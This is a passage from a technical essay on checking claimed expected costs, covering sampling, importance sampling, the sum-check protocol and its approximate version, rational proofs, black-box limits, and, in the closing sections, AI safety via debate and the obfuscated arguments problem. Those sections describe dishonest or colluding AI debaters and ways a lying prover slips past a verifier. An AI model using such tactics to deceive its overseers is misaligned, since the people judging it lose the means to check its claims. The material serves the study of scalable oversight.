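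The failure also helps a dishonest planner, because a claimed figure that omits the loss matches the verifier's own sample 97% of the time.

### Drawing the dangerous scenarios more often

The usual reply is importance sampling, in which the verifier draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and gives each one less weight to compensate. If a scenario has true probability p(x) and the verifier draws it with probability q(x), the verifier multiplies its cost by p(x)/q(x). The average is still correct in expectation, provided that q(x) is above 0 for every scenario with nonzero probability and nonzero cost.

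Suppose the loss of 10^9 happens when two independent risks, each with probability 1/1,000, both occur. The verifier instead draws each risk with probability 1/2. Both then occur in a quarter of the draws, and each of those draws is weighted by (0.001/0.5)², or 4 × 10^−6. The loss therefore counts as 4,000 in a quarter of the draws, which averages to the correct 1,000. A relative standard error of 10% takes 300 draws instead of 10^8.

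The verifier would do best to draw each scenario in proportion to its probability times its cost. Every weighted draw would then equal the expected cost, so one draw would be enough. But to compute these sampling probabilities, the verifier must divide by the sum of all the products, which is the expected cost it was trying to find.

In practice, someone has to know or find out where the losses are. Suppose the plan has a second loss of 10^9, which happens when two other risks of 1/1,000 both occur, and the verifier doesn't know about it. The true contribution of the two losses is 2,000. The second loss has a 0.03% chance of appearing in 300 draws, so the verifier almost always gets about 1,000, and the small spread between draws makes that estimate look reliable.

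The change of probabilities even makes the second loss harder to measure. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that under fairly general conditions, measuring a rare event takes about e^D draws. Here D is the average, over scenarios in which the event happens, of the logarithm of each scenario's probability *given* the event divided by the probability that the verifier draws it. For the first loss, e^D is 4. For the second, it is about 4 million, compared with a million for plain sampling, because the verifier now wastes most of its draws on scenarios where one of the first two risks occurs.

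A small spread among the weighted draws doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any chosen tolerance, there is a fixed sample size at which the estimated variance will probably fall within it, even if the estimate is still far from the truth. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) describes the same danger for systems too complicated to analyze, where a method that misses part of the rare event can systematically underestimate its probability without anyone noticing. Its remedy is to divide the event into regions and draw from a mixture that covers all of them, which again requires finding the regions.

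Automated searches can find many of them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) matched brute-force estimates of rare harmful outputs with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang and colleagues adjusted a language model's weights until it produced a chosen rare event often, then corrected for the change. For the rarest events in their main test, with probabilities from 10^−7 to 10^−9, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used for the adjustment. The estimates were still rough, with 95% typically falling within a factor of 16 of the true probability when each used 128 samples. Yang and colleagues also warn that the correction weights they observe "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

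Knowing how a system works can sometimes remove the need to sample rare events. The Alignment Research Center's essay *Competing with sampling* considers a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with probability 10^−6. Seeing it happen would take about 10^18 samples, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) describes a way to estimate a neural network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. On networks with random weights, this method took less computation than sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100, and the advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer.

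These methods give approximations, and they depend on a correct description of the system. If the three conditions in ARC's example always occurred together, the true probability would be 10^−6, a trillion times the estimate. ARC doesn't require the description to be verifiable, which makes sense for researchers studying their own network but not for a verifier that gets the description from an untrusted prover.

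### What a prover's hints are worth

A prover could tell the verifier where the rare losses are. The verifier can check each hint by pricing the scenario, and then sample such scenarios more often. But a prover that wants the plan to look cheap can withhold any losses it likes.

The hints are more useful to a critic, who can point to the losses to convince the verifier that a plan costs *at least* a certain amount on average. If no cost is negative, the expected value of the weighted average is never above the true expected cost, however the verifier chooses its draws. By Markov's inequality, the average is therefore at least k times the true expected cost with probability at most 1/k. If the verifier makes ten separate estimates and keeps the lowest, that estimate has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of being twice the true value or more. There is no similar limit on how far an estimate can fall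 short, so a planner can't use hints to show that the plan costs *at most* a certain amount on average.

A verifier can achieve more by questioning the prover than by taking its hints. For example, suppose the verifier can only draw samples from an unknown distribution over N possible outcomes. Estimating how many of the outcomes actually occur takes nearly N samples without help, but only about √N with an untrusted prover, according to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026).

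The sum-check verifier doesn't sample scenarios, so the rarity of a loss doesn't matter. The two losses of 10^9 are two more terms in the cost polynomial. If a prover leaves one of them out of the total, the bound on its chance of passing the check is the same as if the total were wrong by a cent. The only extra requirement is a longer prime, with about 24 more bits when the largest possible cost rises from 100 to 10^9.

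| | Random sampling | Sum-check |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Approximate, with a stated margin and confidence | Exact |
| Verifier's cost evaluations | 26,492 for costs up to 100, an error of 1 and 99% confidence | One, at a random point |
| Access to the cost function | The price of any scenario drawn | A formula or program that the verifier can turn into a polynomial |
| Prover's work | None | The exact total and a polynomial for each round, with up to 2^n steps or more |
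| Rare losses | Easy to miss, unless the verifier knows where to look | Included in full |

### Which averages are worth a proof?

Sampling is enough when the worst possible cost, B, is not too many times larger than the error the verifier can accept, t. At 99% confidence, Hoeffding's bound requires about 2.65 × (B/t)² scenarios. That is 26,492 scenarios, as before, if B is a hundred times t, and 2.6 trillion if B is a million times t. Most budgets are closer to the first case, and for them sum-check would add a lot of work without providing useful information.

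Sum-check is most useful when a planner claims that the expected cost is *at most* X and the plan could suffer enormous losses in rare combinations of events that nobody can list. Sampling is least reliable in these cases, and it usually errs in the planner's favor by underestimating the cost. But the plan must have too many scenarios for the verifier to add up and not too many for the prover to handle. This limits sum-check to plans with around 60 risks, if the prover is very powerful, and larger plans whose structure gives the prover a shortcut.

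Errors in the assumed probabilities also matter more in these cases. If the chance of losing 10^9 is two in a million instead of one in a million, the expected loss is 1,000 higher, and neither sampling nor the sum-check protocol would reveal the mistake. People seldom know the probability of a rare disaster to within a factor of two. An exact check is therefore most useful where the probabilities are true by definition, as in a lottery, a randomized algorithm or a contract that specifies the model for calculating its price.

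## Can it check an estimate rather than an exact figure?

Few cost models produce exact totals. Most use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every step and might make a figure wrong in the fifteenth digit. A prover may also have averaged the costs of only a random sample of scenarios, which might make the figure wrong in the third digit.

The ordinary protocol can check only exact figures, because "nearly right" has no meaning modulo a prime. If the true total is 640, a claim of 641 is as false as a claim of 5. With floating-point numbers, even two honest parties can get slightly different totals, because the result of a long addition depends on the order of the terms, and programmers usually can't control that order on a graphics processor.

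### Checks with a tolerance

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) adapts the protocol to rounded arithmetic, using real or complex numbers instead of remainders. In the version for real numbers, the verifier draws each challenge from a set S of evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. It checks that two values differ by at most a tolerance, rather than that they are equal. The tolerance is δ in round 1, δ/2 in round 2 and so on, down to δ/2^n when the verifier evaluates g itself. The tolerance halves each time because the remaining sum has half as many terms.

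If each arithmetic operation is off by at most ε, an honest prover always passes as long as δ is at least about d · 2^n · ε. The factor 2^n is needed because the final tolerance, δ/2^n, must still cover the verifier's own rounding error.

In the exact protocol, a cheating prover has to hope that a challenge hits one of a few points where its polynomial is correct. With tolerances it can also make its error smaller a little at a time. Take the three-risk plan again, with its true total of 640, and a prover that claims 608 to bring the expected cost down from 20 to 19. The honest first message is 330 + 380X − 400X². The prover subtracts 16(1 − 2X)² and sends

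314 + 444X − 464X².

The values at 0 and 1 are 314 and 294, which add up to 608. The part the prover subtracted is 16 at both ends but close to 0 around the middle of the interval. If the challenge is 0.4, the error in the claim drops from 32 to 0.64. If the verifier allows degree 2 in every round, the prover can do the same in the next two rounds, and challenges of 0.25 and 0.7 reduce the error to 0.08 and then to 0.0064. With δ = 0.2, the final tolerance is 0.2/8 = 0.025, so the verifier accepts. This strategy succeeds slightly more than half the time, even though the claimed total is off by 160 times δ.

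### Where a polynomial can be small

Counting the zeros of a polynomial says nothing about how often it is merely close to zero. Bitan and colleagues therefore use an inequality that Evgeny Remez published in 1936. Suppose a polynomial of degree d reaches the size M somewhere on an interval. Then it can be smaller than c on at most a fraction

4 · (c/M)^(1/d)

of that interval. A polynomial of degree 2, for example, can be below a millionth of its maximum on at most 0.4% of the interval. Large reductions of the error are therefore unlikely in any one round, but the proof also has to deal with many modest reductions in a row. It does this by following the distribution of the error through all the rounds together. If the claimed total is off by more than Δ, the verifier accepts with probability at most

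nd/|S| + 2^n · ((n + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c_d).

The first term is the bound from the exact protocol, with p replaced by the number of possible challenges. The second term accounts for the gradual shrinking. The constant c_d is roughly 3d for real numbers and 2d for complex numbers, where the challenges are points on a circle.

### How many digits this takes

Under the theorem, for a soundness error of 1/2, the undetected error Δ can be as large as nd · 2^(O(nd)) times the arithmetic error ε, where O(nd) stands for some fixed multiple of nd. We can convert this to digits for degree 2, where the constant c_2 is about 5.86 over the real numbers and 3.97 over the complex numbers. We also assume that δ is exactly d · 2^n · ε and set each of the two terms in the bound to 1/4.

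| Variables | Numbers used | Δ/δ | Δ/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | real | 10^40 | 10^46 |
| 20 | complex | 10^28 | 10^34 |
| 60 | real | 10^111 | 10^129 |
| 60 | complex | 10^76 | 10^94 |

To guarantee a total to the nearest cent with 60 variables, the parties would need about 129 digits beyond the cent in their calculations, or 94 if they used complex numbers. Ordinary double-precision numbers hold about 16 significant digits in all. Software can provide the extra digits, but the calculations are then slower than with the processor's built-in arithmetic.

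The formula somewhat overstates the loss of precision. For 30 variables of degree 2 over the complex numbers, it gives a Δ/δ of about 2^132, while a numerical calculation by Bitan and colleagues gives 2^111. But most of the loss is real. If the prover in a larger plan used the quadratic trick in every round, each round would typically shrink the error e², or about 7.4, times as much as it shrinks the tolerance. About half the time, the prover would escape detection with an error of 10^17 times δ after 20 rounds, and nearly 10^52 times δ after 60.

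Replacing the live verifier with a hash function makes matters much worse, because the prover can then try many slightly different messages in each round and keep the one whose challenge shrinks the error most. Bitan and colleagues prove that the chance of success per attempt is at most about 2 · (δ/Δ)^(1/(nd)) over the complex numbers, and that a prover can come close to this bound. To keep that chance below 2^−40 with 60 variables of degree 2, Δ/δ would have to be 2^4920, a number with almost 1,500 decimal digits.

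The paper's own application has fewer variables. Someone owns two lists of about a billion numbers each, stored at two different hospitals, and wants to show that the lists are almost uncorrelated. The correlation is a sum over 2^30 positions, so it needs 30 variables. The 111 extra binary digits fit into two more machine words per number. With 227 extra digits, the soundness error falls below one in a billion.

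### Rounding first and then calculating exactly

The usual alternative is fixed-point encoding. The parties round every input to a fixed number of decimal places and run the exact protocol on the rounded inputs. The verifier then has a proof of the exact result for those inputs and can work out separately how much the rounding affects the result.

The rounding error in an expected cost is easy to bound. Changing one probability by η moves that much probability between two groups of scenarios, so it changes the expected cost by at most η times the largest possible cost. Suppose a plan has 60 independent risks and costs at most 10 million dollars. Rounding each probability to 11 decimal places changes it by at most 5 × 10^−12. Together, the 60 changes move the expected cost by at most 0.3 cents.

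The scaled total can now be as large as 10^669, a number with 2,223 binary digits, but a much shorter prime is enough. The prover can first send the whole total. The verifier then picks a random prime with 128 binary digits, and they run the protocol modulo that prime. A false total would pass this step only if the prime divided its difference from the true total. That difference has at most 17 prime factors of this length, and there are about 2 × 10^36 such primes. The 60 rounds then take about 3 kilobytes. Bitan and colleagues discuss several recent proof systems that use random primes in this way.

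For a plan with a short exact formula, fixed-point encoding gives a stronger guarantee than the approximate protocol and uses shorter numbers. The approximate protocol has an advantage when the model rounds repeatedly. Rounding isn't a polynomial operation, so an exact proof that reproduces each rounding step needs extra variables for the digits. The approximate protocol can treat all those small deviations as part of the tolerance.

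The sum-check protocol can't yet check estimates for calculations with many layers, such as neural networks. The GKR protocol checks these calculations layer by layer, but it relies on a fact about polynomials in several variables that has no useful approximate version, because such a polynomial can be tiny on most of its domain and still large elsewhere. Bitan and colleagues leave this extension to future work.

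### A prover that has only sampled

Bitan and colleagues don't consider whether a prover could estimate its partial sums by sampling and rely on the tolerance to cover the errors, but their bounds imply that this wouldn't work for a large plan.

If the verifier makes δ as large as the sampling error, say one dollar, a prover that samples carefully in every round may pass. But with 60 variables of degree 2, passing guarantees only that the claimed total is within about 10^111 dollars of the true one. The quadratic trick shows that no better analysis could bring this bound below 10^51 dollars.

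The verifier could instead choose the accuracy first, such as one cent, and set δ to 10^−111 cents to achieve it. The prover's messages must then be accurate to within δ. Even if the individual costs varied by only about a cent, sampling would take around 10^222 draws to reach that accuracy, while adding up all 2^60 scenarios takes about 10^18 steps.

Combining sampling with cheating doesn't work either. A prover that can add up 2^30 terms could sample for the first 30 rounds. After that, it would know the correct polynomials and could shrink its error gradually. This would typically gain a factor of 10^26, which is far from enough.

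### Showing that a set is large

An older protocol, introduced by Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser in 1986, is approximate by design. It lets a prover show that a set has at least roughly a given number of members, provided that the verifier can check whether any particular item belongs to the set.

Say a critic claims that at least 2^30 of a plan's 2^60 scenarios end in bankruptcy. If every risk has even odds, that is a probability of about one in a billion. The verifier chooses a random rule that sorts the scenarios into 2^31 boxes, then picks one box at random. The critic has to produce a scenario from that box in which the plan goes bankrupt.

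The sorting rule is a hash function. A box number has 31 binary digits. For each digit, the verifier picks a random subset of the 60 risks and tosses a coin. The digit records whether an odd or even number of the chosen risks occur in the scenario, and it is flipped if the coin lands heads. Any two scenarios then land in random boxes, independently of each other.

If there are 2^30 bankruptcies, the chosen box contains half a bankruptcy on average. The probability that it contains at least one is a little lower, because some boxes contain several, but it is at least 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8. If there are 2^29 bankruptcies, that probability is at most 1/4, and the critic can't produce a scenario that doesn't exist. The verifier repeats the test with new rules and accepts if the critic succeeds in more than 5/16 of the attempts. By Hoeffding's bound, 590 repetitions are enough to tell the two cases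 apart with 99% confidence.

The verifier evaluates at most 590 scenarios. The critic has to search boxes of about 540 million scenarios each, or about 3 × 10^11 scenarios in all, which is about as many as the verifier would need to estimate the probability by plain sampling. The protocol therefore moves the search for rare events from the verifier to the prover, without requiring the prover to know the exact count.

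The claim holds only up to a factor of two. To narrow this, the critic can make the same kind of claim about lists of seven bankruptcies. If a set has N members, there are N^7 such lists, so a factor of two in the number of lists corresponds to only about 10% in N, but the search becomes far larger. *6.841 Advanced Complexity Theory* (Sudan and Glasser, 2007) describes a variant that always accepts true claims but needs a wider gap, a factor of 10n², or 36,000 for 60 risks.

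### Why "at most" is harder

A planner usually wants to show that bankruptcies are rare. The box test can't do this, because a prover can make the set look small by falsely claiming to have found nothing in the box. In general, there is no known short proof that a box is empty.

A method for showing that any such set has *at most* roughly N members could also show that a formula has no solutions, because a rough count can tell none from many, and adding unused variables turns a single solution into many. Azar and Micali (2012) recall in *Rational Proofs* that if a verifier could use random numbers to check a one-message proof that a formula has no solutions, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to a few levels. Most theorists think it does not collapse. The sum-check protocol avoids this obstacle by using many rounds, and it needs the exact count to do so.

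The verifier can check an upper bound if it has a random member of the set and keeps it secret. The verifier tells the prover only which box the member is in. If the set is small, that member is probably the only one in its box, so the prover can name it, but if the set is large, the box has many members and the prover has to guess. In the example, though, the verifier would need about a billion draws to find a random bankruptcy.

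### Paying for a correct answer

Azar and Micali's approach is to pay the prover in such a way that it earns most, on average, by telling the truth. The prover sends only its answer. For a claim about probability, it reports a number q. The verifier then draws a single random scenario, sets b to 1 if the event happens in it and 0 if not, and pays

1 − (b − q)².

This is a version of a rule that Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for scoring weather forecasts. (Azar and Micali's reward is twice as large and runs from 0 to 2.) If the true probability is P, the average payment is

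1 − P(1 − P) − (q − P)².

Only the last term depends on the report q, and it is smallest when q equals P. If the true value P is 0.31, a prover that reports 0.31 receives 0.7861 on average. If it reports 0.30 instead, it receives an average of 0.7860, which is 0.0001 less.

Reporting a count works the same way, with q equal to the count divided by 2^n, so this one-message scheme covers every problem in #P. The verifier evaluates the formula once, at an ordinary scenario, and needs no polynomial or prime.

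The rule also works for expected costs if the verifier divides them by the largest possible cost. In the three-risk plan, the largest possible cost is 100, so the true expected cost of 20 becomes 0.20. A prover that claims 19 again loses 0.0001.

Unlike the sum-check verifier, this verifier never catches a lie. It can't determine from one random scenario whether the expected cost is 19 or 20, so it has to accept whatever the prover reports. The method relies entirely on the assumption that the prover wants the reward and has no stronger reason to lie. Azar and Micali note that the prover doesn't have to be a person who wants money, because any process that maximizes the reward function will work.

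A planner usually has interests besides the reward. If the reward is at most $10,000, reporting a cost of 19 instead of 20 loses the planner $1 on average. Suppose the planner also earns $1 from elsewhere for every unit it takes off the reported cost. Its best report is then 19.5, which earns it 50 cents and loses it 25 cents of the reward on average. Because the penalty grows with the square of the error, it barely rises for small errors, so even a weak outside interest causes some distortion.

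### When the penalty is too small to matter

The penalty for very small errors is almost zero. If a prover's count is off by one, q is off by 2^−n, and the expected loss is 2^−2n. With 60 variables, that is less than 10^−36 of the maximum reward.

A prover can also make a large error and forfeit little of its reward if the costs have a long tail. In the earlier plan, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10^9 adds 1,000 to the expected cost. A prover that leaves this loss out is off by 1,000/10^9, or one millionth, and forfeits a trillionth of the reward. The verifier would have to offer a trillion dollars for the omission to cost the prover even one dollar.

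A prover can take part with only an estimate, because the penalty depends on how far off the estimate is. But the rule gives it little reason to improve that estimate. In the three-risk plan, a prover that averages m random scenarios and can earn up to $1,000 loses an average of about $32.50/m to sampling error. If each draw costs it a millionth of a dollar, it does best to stop after about 5,700 draws, with a typical error of 0.24 in the expected cost. It will have spent about half a cent on draws that the verifier could have bought itself.

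*Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) measures this weakness by the utility gap. A scheme with a maximum reward of 1 has a utility gap of u if every wrong answer lowers the prover's average reward by at least 1/u. A small u gives even a lazy prover a reason to do the work. Counting with Brier's rule over 60 variables has a utility gap of about 2^120.

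Chen and colleagues also show when the verifier can use payments to avoid relying on the prover's motives. Given a payment between 0 and 1, the verifier accepts with probability equal to the payment. If the average payments for true statements are clearly separated from those for false ones, the result is an ordinary interactive proof, which holds up against any prover.

Later work has made rational proofs more practical for calculations the prover can finish in a reasonable time. Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, build on a scheme in which the prover reveals the two inputs of the last step, the verifier picks one at random, and they repeat this back to the start. This resembles the coin-toss splitting that failed for sums over 2^60 scenarios. A false result may be caught on only one of the possible paths, but a calculation with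 few layers has few enough paths that the risk of being caught matters to a prover who wants to be paid. Campanelli and colleagues also prove that short rational proofs with a noticeable penalty for wrong answers are impossible for NP in general.

*Rational Sumchecks* (Guo, Hubacek and colleagues, 2015) applies the idea to the sums that the sum-check protocol handles. Its version still gives the prover a reason to be truthful when the polynomial has a high degree, where the ordinary protocol loses its guarantee.

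## What if the cost can be observed but not written down?

The sum-check protocol ends with the verifier evaluating the cost polynomial at a random point, which requires a formula or a program. Some costs have neither. A city may have to ask residents how badly they would take a plan. An engineer may have to load a bracket to learn whether it survives, and a supplier may let customers run its pricing simulator without showing them the code. In each case you can name a scenario and get its cost, but you can't see how the cost is determined. Computer scientists call such a function a black box, or an oracle.

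The verifier can still estimate the average by sampling, but no single prover, however powerful, can prove the exact total to it.

### One costly scenario among 2^60

Suppose a plan has 60 yes/no factors and a black-box cost that is 0 in every scenario. A prover claims that the total is 0. The claim is true, so an honest prover can get it accepted in any interactive proof.

Now suppose we pick a scenario s at random and raise its cost in the black box above 0, which makes the claim false. A dishonest prover sends exactly what the honest prover would have sent for the all-zero box. The verifier also looks up some costs itself. Unless it looks up s, those costs are all 0 and it sees exactly what it would have seen with the all-zero box, so it accepts the false claim.

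The verifier is unlikely to look up s. With the all-zero box, the two parties' random numbers determine which scenarios the verifier looks up. If it looks up at most q scenarios, a randomly chosen s is among them with probability at most q/2^60. For a billion lookups, this is about 8.7 × 10^−10, so the verifier accepts the false total with probability above 0.999999999.

More rounds or cleverer questions don't help, because the argument doesn't depend on what the two parties say to each other. Even if the verifier need only accept true claims with probability 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3, it still has to look up at least a third of all the scenarios.

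The hidden cost can be any number the box can return. One scenario barely changes the average if the cost has a known maximum, but without a known maximum, the error in the expected cost has no limit.

### A box that defeats every verifier

This argument covers only one verifier at a time, and different verifiers may miss different scenarios. Fortnow and Sipser's 1988 result used an artificial setting that made interactive proofs for claims of absence look unlikely. That result needs a single black box that defeats every verifier.

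Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser's *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* gives a construction that works even against many cooperating provers who can't talk to each other. They list all possible fast verifiers and assign each one its own question length, long enough that the verifier can look up only a tiny fraction of the questions of that length. The claim to prove is that the box answers "yes" to every question of that length. Some question comes up in fewer than half of the verifier's possible runs, so changing its answer to "no" can't turn a near-certain acceptance into a near-certain rejection. They therefore make the box answer "yes" either to every question of that length or to all but that one, whichever the verifier gets wrong.

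Goldreich (2003) summarizes joint work from 1994 showing that some claims of absence have no interactive proof, even when the box's answers are random rather than designed to prevent one.

A theorem *relativizes* if it stays true when all the parties have access to the same black box. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow recalls that he and Sipser conjectured that some claims of absence have no interactive proofs even without a black box. He then helped refute the conjecture with the protocol for the permanent, whose proof could not relativize.

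### What one question outside 0 and 1 is worth

The hidden-scenario argument doesn't apply to the sum-check protocol because the verifier queries the cost's multilinear extension at points that aren't scenarios. With three factors, let the cost be 1 at (1, 1, 0) and 0 everywhere else. Its multilinear extension is x1x2(1 − x3), which is 0 at seven of the eight scenarios. At (5, 3, 7), however, it equals 5 × 3 × (−6) = −90, whereas the extension of the all-zero cost is 0.

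With 60 factors, the extension of a single costly scenario is its cost times a product of 60 terms, each of the form x or 1 − x. Modulo p = 2^61 − 1, this product is 0 at a random point with probability below 60/p, or about 3 in 10^17. Evaluating the extension at one random point will therefore almost certainly show that a costly scenario exists, even when a billion ordinary lookups would almost certainly miss it.

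But no resident can say what a plan would cost if the variable for "the levee fails" were 5. A simulator might accept 5 and return something, but there is no reason to expect its output to match the polynomial. The prover could calculate the right value by adding up 2^60 terms, but the verifier would have to trust the result.

Fortnow shows that the missing extension accounts for the difference. He constructs black boxes that also return values of their own multilinear extensions, and proves that IP = PSPACE holds for all of them.

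In 2008, Aaronson and Wigderson turned this observation into a general test of proof techniques in *Algebrization*. They compare two kinds of computation by giving one the black box and the other both the box and a low-degree extension of it. Results that still hold after this change "algebrize", as IP = PSPACE does. In a 2023 talk on that work, also titled *Algebrization*, Comer and Duve state this version of IP = PSPACE: any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and a box A has an interactive proof in which the verifier may query the extension of A.

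If the risks are independent, a verifier that can query the *multilinear* extension of the cost doesn't need a prover, because one query at the vector of probabilities gives the expected cost. The prover becomes useful when the total contains products of black-box values.

For example, two reviewers each judge the same 2^59 scenarios, and a loss occurs in a scenario exactly when both flag it. Each term of the total is the product of their two answers. The verifier can check the number of losses through 59 rounds with a prover, followed by one query to each reviewer's extension.

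Without a prover, it would need exponentially many questions. The reason is that two people who each hold half of the table can answer any question about its extension by adding up the terms for their own halves and exchanging the totals. *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String* (Chen, Hu and Ren, 2025) also uses this property. If a few such questions could reveal whether the reviewers ever agree, two people could find out whether two enormous lists share an entry by exchanging very little data. A classical theorem rules that out, even if they use random numbers and accept a small chance of error.

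### Two provers who disagree

Cooperating provers don't help with a black box, but opposed ones do. Call them Alice, who defends the total, and Bob, who attacks it.

1. Alice splits her total into two parts, one for the scenarios where the first factor is 0 and one for those where it is 1. The verifier checks that they add up.
2. Bob points to the part he says is false.
3. Alice splits that part by the next factor, and they continue in the same way.

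After 60 rounds, one scenario is left, along with the value Alice has claimed for it. The verifier looks up that scenario's cost, multiplies it by the scenario's probability and compares the product with Alice's value.

In the three-risk plan, the scaled total is 640. If Alice claims 608, she might split it into 330 and 278. The true parts are 330 and 310, so Bob points to the second. She splits 278 into 120 and 158, where the true values are 120 and 190, and Bob again points to the second. Finally, she splits 158 into 90 and 68. Bob points to the 68, which belongs to the scenario where all three risks happen. The verifier looks up that scenario's cost, which is 100, multiplies it by the weight of 1, and rejects because the result is not 68.

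If a total is false, at least one of its two parts is false, so Bob can always point to a false one if he knows the true sums. If the total is true, Alice can always give the true parts, leaving Bob no false part to point to. The verifier needs no random numbers or prime, and it looks up only an ordinary scenario, so the method works for any black box.

This splitting procedure failed when the verifier chose the parts by coin toss, but it works here because Bob knows where the error is.

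The halving also works with estimates, which the sum-check protocol handles badly. Suppose Alice states averages instead of totals, and every factor has even odds. If she understates the average cost by 5, she must understate it by at least 5 in one of the two halves. Bob follows that half each time, so the error never shrinks, and Alice ends up understating the cost of a single scenario by at least 5.

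Both provers can therefore work with samples. If an honest Alice knows each average to within 0.01, she can spread any mismatch evenly over the two halves. Her error then grows by at most 0.01 per round and is at most 0.61 after 60 rounds. A Bob with equally accurate estimates may not choose the best half, reducing the gap between the claim and the true value by at most 0.02 per round more than the best choice would. If the verifier allows a gap of 0.61 in the final scenario, honest claims pass and claims that are off by more than about 1.8 fail.

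For costs between 0 and 100, each prover would have to draw about 500 million scenarios for every estimate, while the verifier looks up one. The verifier would need about 8,000 lookups to reach the same precision by sampling alone. Using the provers is therefore worthwhile only if lookups are very hard for the verifier and very easy for the provers.

### What the opponent has to know

The protocol gives the right answer if the side that is right also plays well. The verifier doesn't have to know in advance which side that is. But if Alice lies and Bob is colluding with her, he can point to a true part of her claim and let her answer honestly from then on.

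An honest Bob still has to find the false part. If he picks correctly 99% of the time and Alice confines her error to one scenario, he catches her only about 55% of the time, because all 60 picks must be right and 0.99^60 is about 0.55. If he can only guess, he does no better than flipping a coin for each pick.

For exact totals, finding the false part is as hard for Bob as computing the total is for Alice. By the hidden-scenario argument, provers who can only look up costs must also look up nearly all 2^60 scenarios, since any one they skip might be the costly one. The supplier that wrote the simulator can use its code to take shortcuts. Human judgments have no such code, so the provers would have to predict what people would say about 10^18 scenarios, almost none of which anyone has considered.

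### Debate between AI systems

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar contest for training AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, narrowing their disagreement until it comes down to a point that a human judge can settle. The judge then decides who wins.

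The human judge is the black box, because people can answer questions but nobody can write their judgment down as a polynomial. Irving and his colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a polynomial-time judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Unlike the one-prover theorem IP = PSPACE, this result relativizes. A statement that alternates between "there exists" and "for all" is a game in which one player chooses the "there exists" values and the other chooses the "for all" values. Once they have chosen all the values, the judge only has to check one case.

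The 2018 theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that the honest debater can still win when it can do only about as much work as the original calculation takes, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

Their first protocol generalizes the halving. For a calculation with T steps, Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this on that half until one step is left. The honest debater needs about T log T steps, and the judge consults the black box the same number of times however large T is. The judge's other work grows with the amount of memory. A running total over 2^60 scenarios needs very little memory, so the judge would have little work, but the debaters would still need more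 than 2^60 steps.

When the memory is large, the debate uses cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of the calculation, Bob points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The debaters can also question separate copies of each other that don't know what has been said so far, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many binary digits the judge has to read. For a logical circuit with s parts, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 digits. For a circuit with a billion parts, this is 33 digits: 30 to identify the part Bob disputes, one for the value Alice claims for it, and two for its inputs. No protocol can do much better, because the judge must read at least log₂ N digits when the result depends on N input digits. A total that depends on 2^60 black-box answers therefore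 requires at least 60 digits, about as many as it takes to identify which scenario to look up.

#### When the answers vary

People don't always give the same answer, so the 2023 paper also covers black boxes that give random answers. Its example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study and states a probability of 3/4 that a human rater would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks many raters and checks whether the share who find one is close enough to 3/4.

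Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long calculation. The theorem therefore assumes that if every probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K × δ. The number of human judgments then grows with K², not with the length of the calculation. The correct side wins with probability at least 3/5, which the judge can raise by repeating the debate.

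A fixed number of judgments can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, K = 1 requires about 20 million judgments to settle one objection. Irving and his colleagues checked a version of the theorem that has different constants in Lean, a program for verifying proofs. Nobody has claimed that either set of constants is the best possible.

The theorem is also of little use for a simple average. Suppose 60% of people would reject a plan, and the calculation is a large poll that reports the majority view. A shift of 10 percentage points in individual opinion would make the two results equally likely, so K is at least 5. The published protocol would then require about 500 million judgments, but asking 265 people is enough to estimate the share to within 10 points with 99% confidence. Debate saves human effort when a long argument depends on many different judgments and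 a small shift in them has little effect on the result.

### Mistakes that neither side can find

Bob may know that Alice is wrong without being able to say where. Suppose that x is the product of two enormous primes and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and says that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob can use a fast test to show that x is not prime, so he knows that one of the ranges must contain a factor. But he would have to factor x to find out which one, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Alice doesn't know the factors either, but she can make her false claim without them.

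This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in experiments with debate. It also affects expected costs. Bob might learn the true total from an auditor he trusts and still be unable to tell which half of Alice's sum is wrong.

Cross-examination avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol meant to keep the shorter debates that come from splitting claims. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into q smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one where she thinks his probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward that increases with the size of his error.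 They repeat this for d rounds, and human judgment settles the last one.

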